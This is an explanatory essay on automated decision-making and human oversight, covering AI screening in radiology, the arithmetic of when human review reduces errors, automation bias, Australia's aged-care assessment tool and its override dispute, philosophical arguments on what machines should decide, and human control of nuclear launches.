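The cost rule shows why even a few such cancers matter. If the AI clears 6,400 of 10,000 scans, including two with cancers that radiologists would have found, the extra chance of error per cleared scan is only 2/6,400, or about 0.03%. If reading a scan costs $20, clearing these scans saves $128,000. Under the rule, clearing them is therefore worthwhile only if a missed cancer counts as a loss of less than $64,000. This calculation leaves out the false alarms that clearing avoids and any good the radiologists do with the time they save, so the true break-even figure would be higher. No trial can determine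 how large a loss a missed cancer should count as.

Other programmes could choose a different cut-off. In the studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, AI cleared between 20% and 70% of scans. Some designs also let the AI recall women with the highest scores, so that radiologists read only the scans with scores in between.

AI may be able to clear a similar share of chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that programs cleared 42.3% of them on average across published studies, and 54.8% in a study of more than half a million. The programs flagged an average of 97.8% of abnormal X-rays, while estimates for radiologists ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%. Those estimates come from different studies, with different diseases and radiologists of varying experience, so they don't show how programs and radiologists would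 compare on the same X-rays.

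## Whether human review corrects the machine

Under deferral, either a machine or a person handles each case. Many organisations instead have a machine produce an answer and a person check it. A reviewer can correct the machine's mistakes but can also replace its right answers with wrong ones, so adding a check doesn't always reduce errors.

### From full human control to full automation

The standard scale for sharing work with a machine comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. They adapted it from one that Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for controlling underwater robots.

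| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the person does all the work |
| 2 | Lists the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it sees fit |
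| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

Parasuraman and his co-authors also split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. In the Swedish mammography trial, for example, software did much of the analysis, but radiologists still decided which women to recall. The three researchers thought designers could often automate the first two stages heavily, but they advised more caution about the choice when mistakes are dangerous and the machine is imperfect.

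A system's official level may differ from how people use it. A program that needs approval is at level 5 on paper, but if the reviewer approves everything without reading it, the program is in effect making the decisions alone. (The EU's highest court took a similar view in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.)

### When a check reduces errors

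Suppose a machine gets a share e of cases wrong. Reviewers catch a share c of its errors and spoil a share s of its correct answers. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s.

Paying people to review a machine's decisions can make those decisions slightly worse. If the machine errs in 5% of cases, and reviewers correct 30% of its errors but change 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones, then in 1,000 cases they correct 15 of the machine's 50 mistakes and add 19 of their own. This raises the error rate from 5% to 5.4%.

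A good machine produces far more correct answers than errors, so reviewers who spoil just 2% of the correct answers can add many errors relative to the number they could fix. In the next table, the reviewers stay the same and only the machine changes.

| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review | Share of errors reviewers must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.6% | 8% |
| 10% | 8.8% | 18% |
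| 5% | 5.4% | 38% |
| 1% | 2.7% | Impossible |

Review helps only when reviewers correct more cases than they spoil. This happens when ec is greater than (1 − e)s, where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and s is the share of its correct decisions that they spoil. For these reviewers, the machine must be wrong in more than 6.25% of cases. If it is wrong in only 1%, even reviewers who caught every error would do harm, because they would correct 1% of cases and spoil almost 2%. A review that worked well with an early version of a program can therefore become harmful as the program improves, even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

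As a machine becomes more accurate, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of its errors, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same scans in a session where half showed cancer, they missed about 12%.

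### What happens when people and AI decide together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

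An organisation can expect better decisions if it gives AI advice to staff who now decide unaided, but worse decisions if it already has a machine more accurate than its staff and lets them make the final choice.

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one experiment, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. One explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment over the machine's.

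On tasks that involved making a decision, such as choosing a diagnosis, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone. On tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, they did slightly better, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. The evidence that the two kinds of task differ is stronger than the evidence of a gain on creative tasks.

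In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results have little bearing on deferral. Explaining the AI's answer to people, or showing them its level of confidence, made no clear difference.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer that was usually reliable. When the computer failed to announce a problem, students who had it responded correctly about 59%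 of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. Students with the computer also followed its wrong instructions when the other instruments plainly contradicted them.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a machine's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing ratings they believed came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of these ratings wrong.

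| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

The drop in accuracy overstates the effect of bad advice if the scans with wrong ratings were harder to read. Even so, the most experienced group got fewer than half of those scans right, although they had as much chance as anyone of seeing what was in the image.

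A language model's answer can be more persuasive than a score because it comes with an argument. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave about half of their 758 management consultants a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. In that half, about 84% of those who worked without GPT-4 reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. The researchers chose the problem to mislead the model, so these figures don't measure how often it would mislead people in ordinary work.

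The opposite mistake is to ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues had 50 doctors work through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those using ordinary reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. These doctors would have done better to copy the model's answers, unlike the consultants, who would have done better to ignore it. Many of the participants evidently didn't know whether to follow the model in a given case, which a reviewer has to know.

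### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that the human role be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them assume people can reliably spot a machine's errors, and that the evidence mostly shows they can't.

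On his account, the policies can also do harm. An agency might hesitate to use an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by itself, but requiring a person to approve each result makes the system look safe enough to adopt. The debate moves from whether the agency should use the algorithm to how staff should supervise it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software vendor can blame the employee who approved the result.

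The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian in time, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She did neglect her duty, but people are known to be bad at watching a machine that almost always works, which was her job.

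Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, and show by experiment that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine and approve the plan before the agency adopted it. He doesn't want agencies to remove people and let the algorithms run.

### What might make reviewers better

Some defenders of oversight reply that these experiments tested reviewers in poor conditions, which organisations can improve. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, supports this view. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. Workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when its score was wrong.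 They could notice a wrong score by comparing it with the details of the call and the family's records.

Training is the most common proposal, but its content seems to matter. The consultants who received a short lesson in using GPT-4 did worse on the misleading problem than those who used it without the lesson. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Doctors who saw advice with errors planted in three of six cases scored 73%, while those who saw only sound advice scored 85%. Experiencing a machine's errors during training may work better than being told about them. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, students who met faults in a diagnostic aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly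 than students who had only heard that it could fail.

Reviewers' time also costs money. If better conditions allow reviewers to catch 60% of a machine's errors and spoil only 0.5% of its correct answers, review cuts a 5% error rate to about 2.5%. At $20 a review, 1,000 reviews cost $20,000 and remove about 25 errors, or about $800 per error. Spending that much to prevent an error makes sense for a decision about surgery but not for one about a $50 refund.

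Another suggestion is for reviewers to record their own view before they see the machine's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded their view first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so the method suits a less accurate machine better than a more accurate one.

Reviewers can correct a machine's decisions only if they have the authority to override them. The bail judges and hiring managers discussed earlier had that authority, but most of the judges made outcomes worse. For Australia's disability programme, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, suggest letting officers replace an automated decision as long as the new one isn't less accurate or contrary to human rights. They also want the agency to train staff in the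 technology and the law.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers meet such a condition. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose an agency adds 200 cases with known wrong answers to its reviewers' work and they catch 60. Their true catch rate is then probably between 24% and 36%, which is below the 38% needed to break even in the earlier example. The agency also has to count how many correct answers they change to wrong ones. Planted cases also make errors less rare, which may keep reviewers alert.

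Green and his critics disagree less than they seem to. He asks agencies to prove that oversight works before they rely on it, and a test like this could provide that proof. He and his critics would still disagree about what an agency should do before it has run such a test.

### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool raises the opposite problem, because people have a large part in each case but cannot reject the algorithm's result. The tool, which replaced an earlier assessment form on 1 July 2024, helps decide how much government-funded care older people receive. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. An algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of funding for continuing home support (HelloCare, 2025), and a separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.

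The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, explains the calculation. The algorithm starts with what the person can and can't do, then accounts for how much help they already have with it. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complex than that of others with similar needs. The published rules set out the first two steps but not the equations for the third.

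In guidance from May 2025, the department told assessors they could accept or adjust the tool's result. After a new Aged Care Act and the Support at Home programme took effect on 1 November 2025, assessors had to accept the result for continuing home support, even if they thought the person needed level 4 and the tool had chosen level 3. They could still override it to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. The department planned to monitor overrides and take up improper ones with the organisations that employ the assessors.

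By law, an official called an assessment delegate makes the final decision, which looks like approval at level 5 of Parasuraman's scale. But the delegate can't approve a different level of home support, so the algorithm in effect makes the choice. People still do most of the first stage, gathering information. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* points out that this is an important difference from Robodebt, which raised debts without anyone speaking to the person.

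The department argued that a binding result would be more consistent, so that people with similar needs would receive similar funding. The evidence on judges and hiring managers gives some support to the worry that unrestricted overrides would undermine this. But that evidence concerned algorithms whose predictions researchers had compared with later events, and nobody had tested the aged-care algorithm in a comparable way.

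The department had collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial in 2023, and it hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review the data. They mainly assessed whether the data suited a system that would run alongside funding decisions in its first year without determining them. They called it prudent to run such a system for a period before funding depended on it. Their review did not cover whether the system would be good enough to replace a human decision-maker.

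### Complaints and reviews

An older person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department to review it. There were 170 such requests in 2024–25 and 989 between November 2025 and early June 2026, according to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. By then the department had finalised 606. It had changed or set aside 132 decisions and upheld 92, while people had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. (These figures leave 65 unexplained.)

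The aged-care minister, Sam Rae, defended the tool in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *TV interview with Minister Rae, Sky News* (2026). He said people had requested a review of less than half a percent of results, and took this as a sign that the system was working well. But many frail people may not know they can request a review, or may not realise that their level is too low. The review outcomes look much worse for the tool. Of the decisions that the department either upheld or changed, it changed 59%. That figure is also a poor guide to the tool's accuracy, because people with the clearest grievances are the most likely to apply.

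According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, independent MP Monique Ryan accused the department of blaming assessors for bad results they weren't allowed to correct. This is close to the blame-shifting Green warned about, except that the assessors had no formal power to intervene.

The department later let assessors reopen an assessment and change their answers, though not the result, as The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports. This helps when someone has recorded a fact wrongly. But if the algorithm is wrong, letting assessors edit only the answers gives them a reason to change truthful ones until the level looks right. The department would then have less reliable data for improving the algorithm.

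### The Senate, the government and the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in April 2026. On 3 June the government announced a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that can progress quickly, because the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. Rae also ordered a three-month review of how the tool sets priorities.

On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore human overrides, despite the government's opposition. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes the bill's three main changes. Assessors could override a result they believed understated someone's needs or priority, decision notices would have to be more transparent, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could seek a backdated reassessment. Shortly before the vote, the government had promised human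 intervention only in "outlier" cases.

Suppose assessors only ever raise the tool's placements. In every 1,000 people, the tool places 50 too low and another 50 too high. Assessors notice 15 of the 50 placed too low (30%) and wrongly raise 19 of the other 950 (2%).

| Per 1,000 people | Before overrides | After overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Level too low | 50 | 35 |
| Level too high | 50 | 68 |
| Total errors | 100 | 103 |

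The total number of errors hardly changes, but fewer people go without care they need, and the government spends more. Someone who thinks a missed need is much worse than an overpayment could reasonably support this bill even if it produced more errors overall. With a fixed budget, though, the extra spending leaves less for other people, perhaps those still in the queue.

On 18 August the Senate went further and passed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, replace it with a tested system designed with clinical experts, and restore human overrides (Australian Greens, *Labor humiliation*, 2026). A Senate motion doesn't bind the government, and the July bill still needed lower house support to become law.

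*Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises the report the Ombudsman published on 26 October. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on explaining automated decisions and the other on having a body to audit them. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman wasn't sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The department cited its 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 as evidence of testing. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law.

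At the time of the report, assessors still had no legal authority to replace the tool's decisions. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to replace results that were clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027.

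The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often it was wrong. Nobody has measured how well assessors would correct it, so there is no way to calculate whether overrides would reduce errors. The government has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due for publication in the first half of 2027. To get the missing figures, the reviewers could have clinicians assess a sample of people without seeing the tool's answers, then compare the clinicians' conclusions with the tool's levels and the levels the original assessors would have chosen.

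## Decisions some say no machine should make

The dispute over Australia's aged-care tool is partly about how often it is wrong, which could be measured. Other objections to machine decisions rest on the idea that a person ought to make certain decisions, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

### Weizenbaum's objection

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what people typed and turning their statements into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts Weizenbaum's alarm at how quickly people became emotionally involved with a program that understood nothing.

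In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum objected to computers acting as judges or psychiatrists, even though he accepted that they might sometimes reach the correct decision.

He gave two reasons for the ban. The first was that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, so it would decide like an outsider in a foreign culture. If that is right, the ban should be permanent. The second, which Berry (2024) quotes at length in *Judging Computation*, was that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. A ban based on this reason would end if someone built a wise computer.

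Moor replied that the comparison with outsiders confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A doctor visiting a remote tribe is an outsider but may make better medical decisions than any of its members. A computer never gets a bacterial infection but may be very good at deciding how to treat one.

This is a good answer to whether a computer could judge well, but it doesn't settle whether a computer should have the authority to judge. Moor himself separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them. A foreign lawyer might know a country's criminal law better than its judges do and still have no right to sentence anyone there. Moor thought people should give a computer the power to make a decision whenever that would best serve their goals and values.

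### Three rules that Moor rejected

Moor considered three simple rules about what computers should never decide. He found each of them plausible and gave a counterexample to each.

| Computers should never make decisions that... | Why it seems right | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| people want to make | People enjoy running their own lives, down to which shoe to put on first | A computer whose medical decisions would save many more lives |
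| people make more competently | Nobody wants a worse doctor | Work so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of quality |
| people can't override | Many stories describe computers that take control | Computer-driven cars that crash far more often when people override them |

The car example is the most important because many laws and company policies rely on overrides. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, computers would cause 5,000, and computers that let passengers take over would cause 15,000. Keeping the override would then cause 10,000 more deaths a year than removing it.

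But Moor's example only shows that passengers shouldn't be able to override the car during a journey. A government could still take all such cars off the road if they turned out to be dangerous. In *Computers in control*, Kuflik (1999) makes this kind of control a condition of handing over any decision. He argues that people can reasonably defer to an expert, whether human or computer, but can't give up responsibility for "background-oversight". They must check from time to time that the expert is doing what they authorised, and be ready to withdraw its authority. Moor's example doesn't count against a rule that people must always be able to withdraw a machine's authority.

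### Ordinary decisions that rank values

Moor did accept one limit, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or which of them take priority. His examples of such goals were promoting human life and happiness and searching for truth. People judge all other decisions by these goals, so they would have nothing left to judge a computer by if it changed them. He thought the limit would rule out very little, because people rarely change their basic goals.

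It looks less narrow when applied to a decision like who should get a donated kidney. Suppose one patient would gain 20 years of life and has waited one year, while another would gain 10 years and has waited eight. A hospital could score each patient by

years gained + w × years waited,

where w is the importance of waiting. If w is 1, the scores are 21 and 18 and the first patient gets the kidney. If w is 2, they are 22 and 26 and the second patient gets it. No medical fact can tell the hospital what w should be, since it expresses a priority between doing the most good and giving people their turn.

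If the hospital's board sets w after a public debate, the computer only applies a priority people have chosen. If a program learns w from past decisions, it copies the priorities of earlier doctors, including any they would be ashamed of. A language model that reads both files and picks a patient has no w that anyone can inspect, but over many cases its choices still favour one value over the other.

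Moor explicitly included priorities among values in his limit, though he might say that choosing between two patients applies our basic values without changing them. Read literally, the limit covers sentencing, bail, medical screening and much of public spending, all of which involve trade-offs that nobody has fully settled in advance. The five AI systems that gave opposite advice about breaking contracts also, in effect, ranked values differently.

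A more practical version of the limit would let machines make such trade-offs only if people can find out and change the priorities the machines follow. Testers could ask a language model to choose between invented patients in hundreds of pairs, vary the waiting times and work out how much weight the model gives to waiting. The hospital's board could then accept that weight or set another. This works best for values that can be put into a scoring formula, and less well for vague standards such as whether a punishment is deserved.

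In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects every argument he considers for a general right to have a person decide. But he would still keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element, because he saw no prospect that machines could make such decisions well. Solove and Matsumi (2024) agree that algorithms aren't ready for the emotional and moral side of decisions about people, and think they may never be.

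Huq's limit depends on what machines can do, so it has to change as they improve. He was writing about programs that predict an outcome from past data. Language models can discuss competing values and give reasons, though the models that Katz and Zamir tested didn't balance rules against justice the way people do.

### Someone to hold responsible

Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that if computers made decisions, nobody would be responsible for "what the machine says", and people would have no basis for challenging it. Moor shared some of this worry, though he was much more open to computers making decisions. A computer can cause harm but can't be morally or legally responsible for it.

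People who work with a machine may also feel less responsible for what happens. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues that computer screens can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between people and the harm they do. The paper deals with systems that help people make decisions, so the problem can arise even when a person officially has the final say.

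The best reply is that people remain responsible for choosing the machine, testing it and continuing to use it. Moor thought they had a continuing duty to ask how competent it was and why it was better than a person for the task. Kuflik's condition also requires someone to keep checking it. A government could name a senior official who must answer for each automated system. That would assign responsibility more clearly than having a junior employee approve thousands of results. Green's account of oversight suggests that the junior employee would mainly take the blame.

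This reply fails if nobody understands the decision well enough to check it. Kuflik warns that people who rely too heavily on computers may lose touch with the experience and insight that went into the programs, which makes them more prone to error. Something like this happened with Australia's age pension, where Services Australia gave staff little practice in checking the system's calculations by hand. An organisation that wants to stay responsible may therefore need people to keep deciding some cases, even if the machine is better at them.

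### Being heard by a person

Another argument is that people affected by a serious decision deserve to put their case to someone who can understand it and answer them. This is partly about accuracy, because those affected may know a fact that the machine lacks. But many people would want a hearing even if it couldn't change the result. US law recognises something like this in the idea that everyone should have a day in court.

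Huq doubts that a human decision is always more respectful than a machine's. A welfare claimant may have to describe embarrassing problems to a powerful stranger, who may be in a hurry or dislike them. Some people might prefer a machine that doesn't judge them. He also thinks that human minds are roughly as opaque as machines, and that a defendant can find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm.

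He discusses a stronger version based on human dignity. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances, because doing so would have treated people as objects. But that judgment limits what the state may do to people, whether a minister or a computer gives the order. Someone who wants a human decision has to show that the machine itself makes the treatment degrading.

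In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret, and in some circumstances people saw the AI's proceedings as no less fair. The gap had more to do with doubts about the AI judge's accuracy and thoroughness than with doubts about whether it understood the person's point of view. A hearing and a decision they can interpret may therefore give people much of what they want from a human judge.

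Kuflik notes that some tasks lose their point if someone else does them, such as choosing a present for a friend or solving the daily crossword. A criminal conviction may be similar, because it expresses blame on behalf of other citizens as well as reporting that somebody broke the law. If a machine can't blame anyone, it can at most predict what a jury would say. This reason for leaving a decision to people is much weaker for a tax assessment, which doesn't involve blame.

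### Mercy and exceptions

A judge can spare someone a punishment that the law allows and the person deserves. An official can waive a rule for a claimant whose circumstances nobody foresaw. People who want to keep humans in these roles fear that a machine would apply the rule every time.

Huq answers that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. He also objects that discretion can hurt people. Starting in 2005, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. Sentencing differences between judges then grew sharply and almost doubled in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

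Larger differences show that a defendant's chance of leniency can depend heavily on which judge hears the case. They don't prove that the sentences were worse, since some judges may have been responding to real differences between defendants.

Huq's point about entitlement is sound, but a legal system can have good reason to allow mercy without promising it to anyone. This doesn't require a person to make the original decision. A machine could apply the ordinary rule, and a separate official could have the power to reduce a penalty or grant an exception. That official would see only people who asked, so asking would need to be easy.

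A machine could be lenient too, but predictable leniency soon becomes a rule. If a tax program always forgives the first late return, taxpayers will come to expect it, and some will plan around it. Automatic forgiveness may be fairer than a favour from a sympathetic official, but it would no longer be mercy as Huq uses the word, meaning something nobody has a claim to.

### Keeping power open to challenge

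Someone who loses a case before a human official can argue with the reasons, appeal, or complain to a superior. Officials can also refuse an order they think is unlawful, or tell a newspaper about it. A government that replaces officials with software removes these obstacles and can act against far more people at little extra cost. Robodebt, for example, sent out large numbers of debt notices.

Huq takes this concern seriously and accepts that slowing the state down can be useful. He thinks there might be an obligation to keep a human role if it led an army to use lethal drones less without seriously harming its war effort. But he doubts that a right for individuals would achieve much. People who face a powerful agency alone are often in a weak position, and those who use the right may not be those who need it most. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives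 the example of wealthy parents who challenge their children's low but correct grades and persuade officials to raise them.

Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Only 20 of those 50 people appeal, as do 150 people whose claims were correctly refused. If officials reverse 16 of the 20 wrong refusals but also 20 of the 150 correct ones, the number of errors rises from 50 to 54.

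Huq therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A person could demand that the system use sound data and respect privacy, equality and fair procedure, but couldn't demand that a human decide the case. Regulators would test the whole system and fix its faults for everyone. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums this up as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. (European law does give people a right concerning decisions made solely by machines.)

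This would help people who never appeal, but it relies on the regulators to notice what is wrong. In Robodebt, the Ombudsman examined the business rules and reported that they matched the law. Two recipients had to go to court to make the government stop. Tribunals had set aside some of the debts earlier, and the department could have learned from those cases if it had wanted to.

Individual appeals are useful even if they correct few errors, because they give someone outside the agency a reason to look closely at a case. Huq concedes that they might help reveal problems across a system. They could reveal more of these problems if the agency published the results of appeals and had to explain any pattern of reversals.

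### What people object to

Many people share Weizenbaum's intuition. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of people in the United States and Canada. In most of them, one group read about a person who made a life-or-death or parole decision, and another read about a machine that did the same. Both groups then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that person or machine to make such decisions.

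| Decision | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist, averaged over success and failure | 3.53 | 1.90 |

A good result made the machine more acceptable, but still less acceptable than a person. Participants also thought the machines were less able to think than people and almost unable to feel, and these beliefs statistically explained part of their aversion. Giving the medical computer an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions made no clear difference.

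These results don't show that people would reject a machine they knew to be better. One successful operation is little evidence of how often a computer is right. In another study, participants chose whether a doctor or a computer would decide on the surgery. Only 7% chose the computer when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%.

That suggests that evidence of a large advantage can overcome most people's objection, but not that of a sizeable minority. The advantage had to be obvious, though. When participants rated only the doctor or only the computer, a higher success rate made no clear difference. Of 100 people in a further study, 64 wanted a doctor who took the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer alone. Bigman and Gray didn't compare moral decisions with other kinds, so some of the aversion may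 apply to machines in general.

Later research is more mixed. In *Moral Psychological Exploration of the Asymmetry Effect in AI-Assisted Euthanasia Decisions* (2025), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept a decision to turn off life support when it came from an AI than from a human doctor, even if the AI only gave advice. The difference disappeared when the decision was to keep life support on, or when the patient was awake and asked to die. Earlier work by Laakasuo, described in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, suggested that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to protect a patient's autonomy by disobeying orders.

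People can also think highly of a machine's moral advice. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. People can like a machine's advice and still not want it to decide, as most of Bigman and Gray's 100 participants showed.

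Public opinion can't show whether an objection is justified. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a program that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes. Huq notes that the people who then made the decisions found far fewer. But an agency that ignores these objections may lose the public's cooperation. Attitudes may also change, and Huq suspects that what seems dehumanising today will seem normal to our children.

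### Launching nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, the US president, Joe Biden, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Peru and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia, which has the largest stockpile, joined neither statement.

The agreement between Biden and Xi is a political statement with no legal force. It doesn't define human control or give either country a way to inspect the other's command systems. Biden left office two months later, and the agreement doesn't bind his successors. In December 2024 the US Congress separately declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

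Those who care only about outcomes have good reason to support human control over nuclear launches, even if they would accept Moor's cars without overrides. Real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm will be false. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a million days, it would detect one real attack and give about 1,000 false alarms. A machine that launched at every alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every three years. Even if engineers made false alarms a hundred times rarer, there would still be ten false alarms for every real attack.

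In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. One good guess doesn't prove that officers are generally better than machines at recognizing false alarms, and another officer might have reported an attack.

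People don't have to be better than machines to justify human control, as long as a launch needs both a machine's warning and a person's approval. If the machine raised one false alarm every 1,000 days and the person wrongly approved one in 1,000 of them, there would be one mistaken launch every million days instead of every 1,000. The drawback is that the person might also refuse to retaliate against a real attack. But a country with missiles on submarines can usually retaliate later, so refusing is easier to correct than a mistaken launch, which can't be called back.

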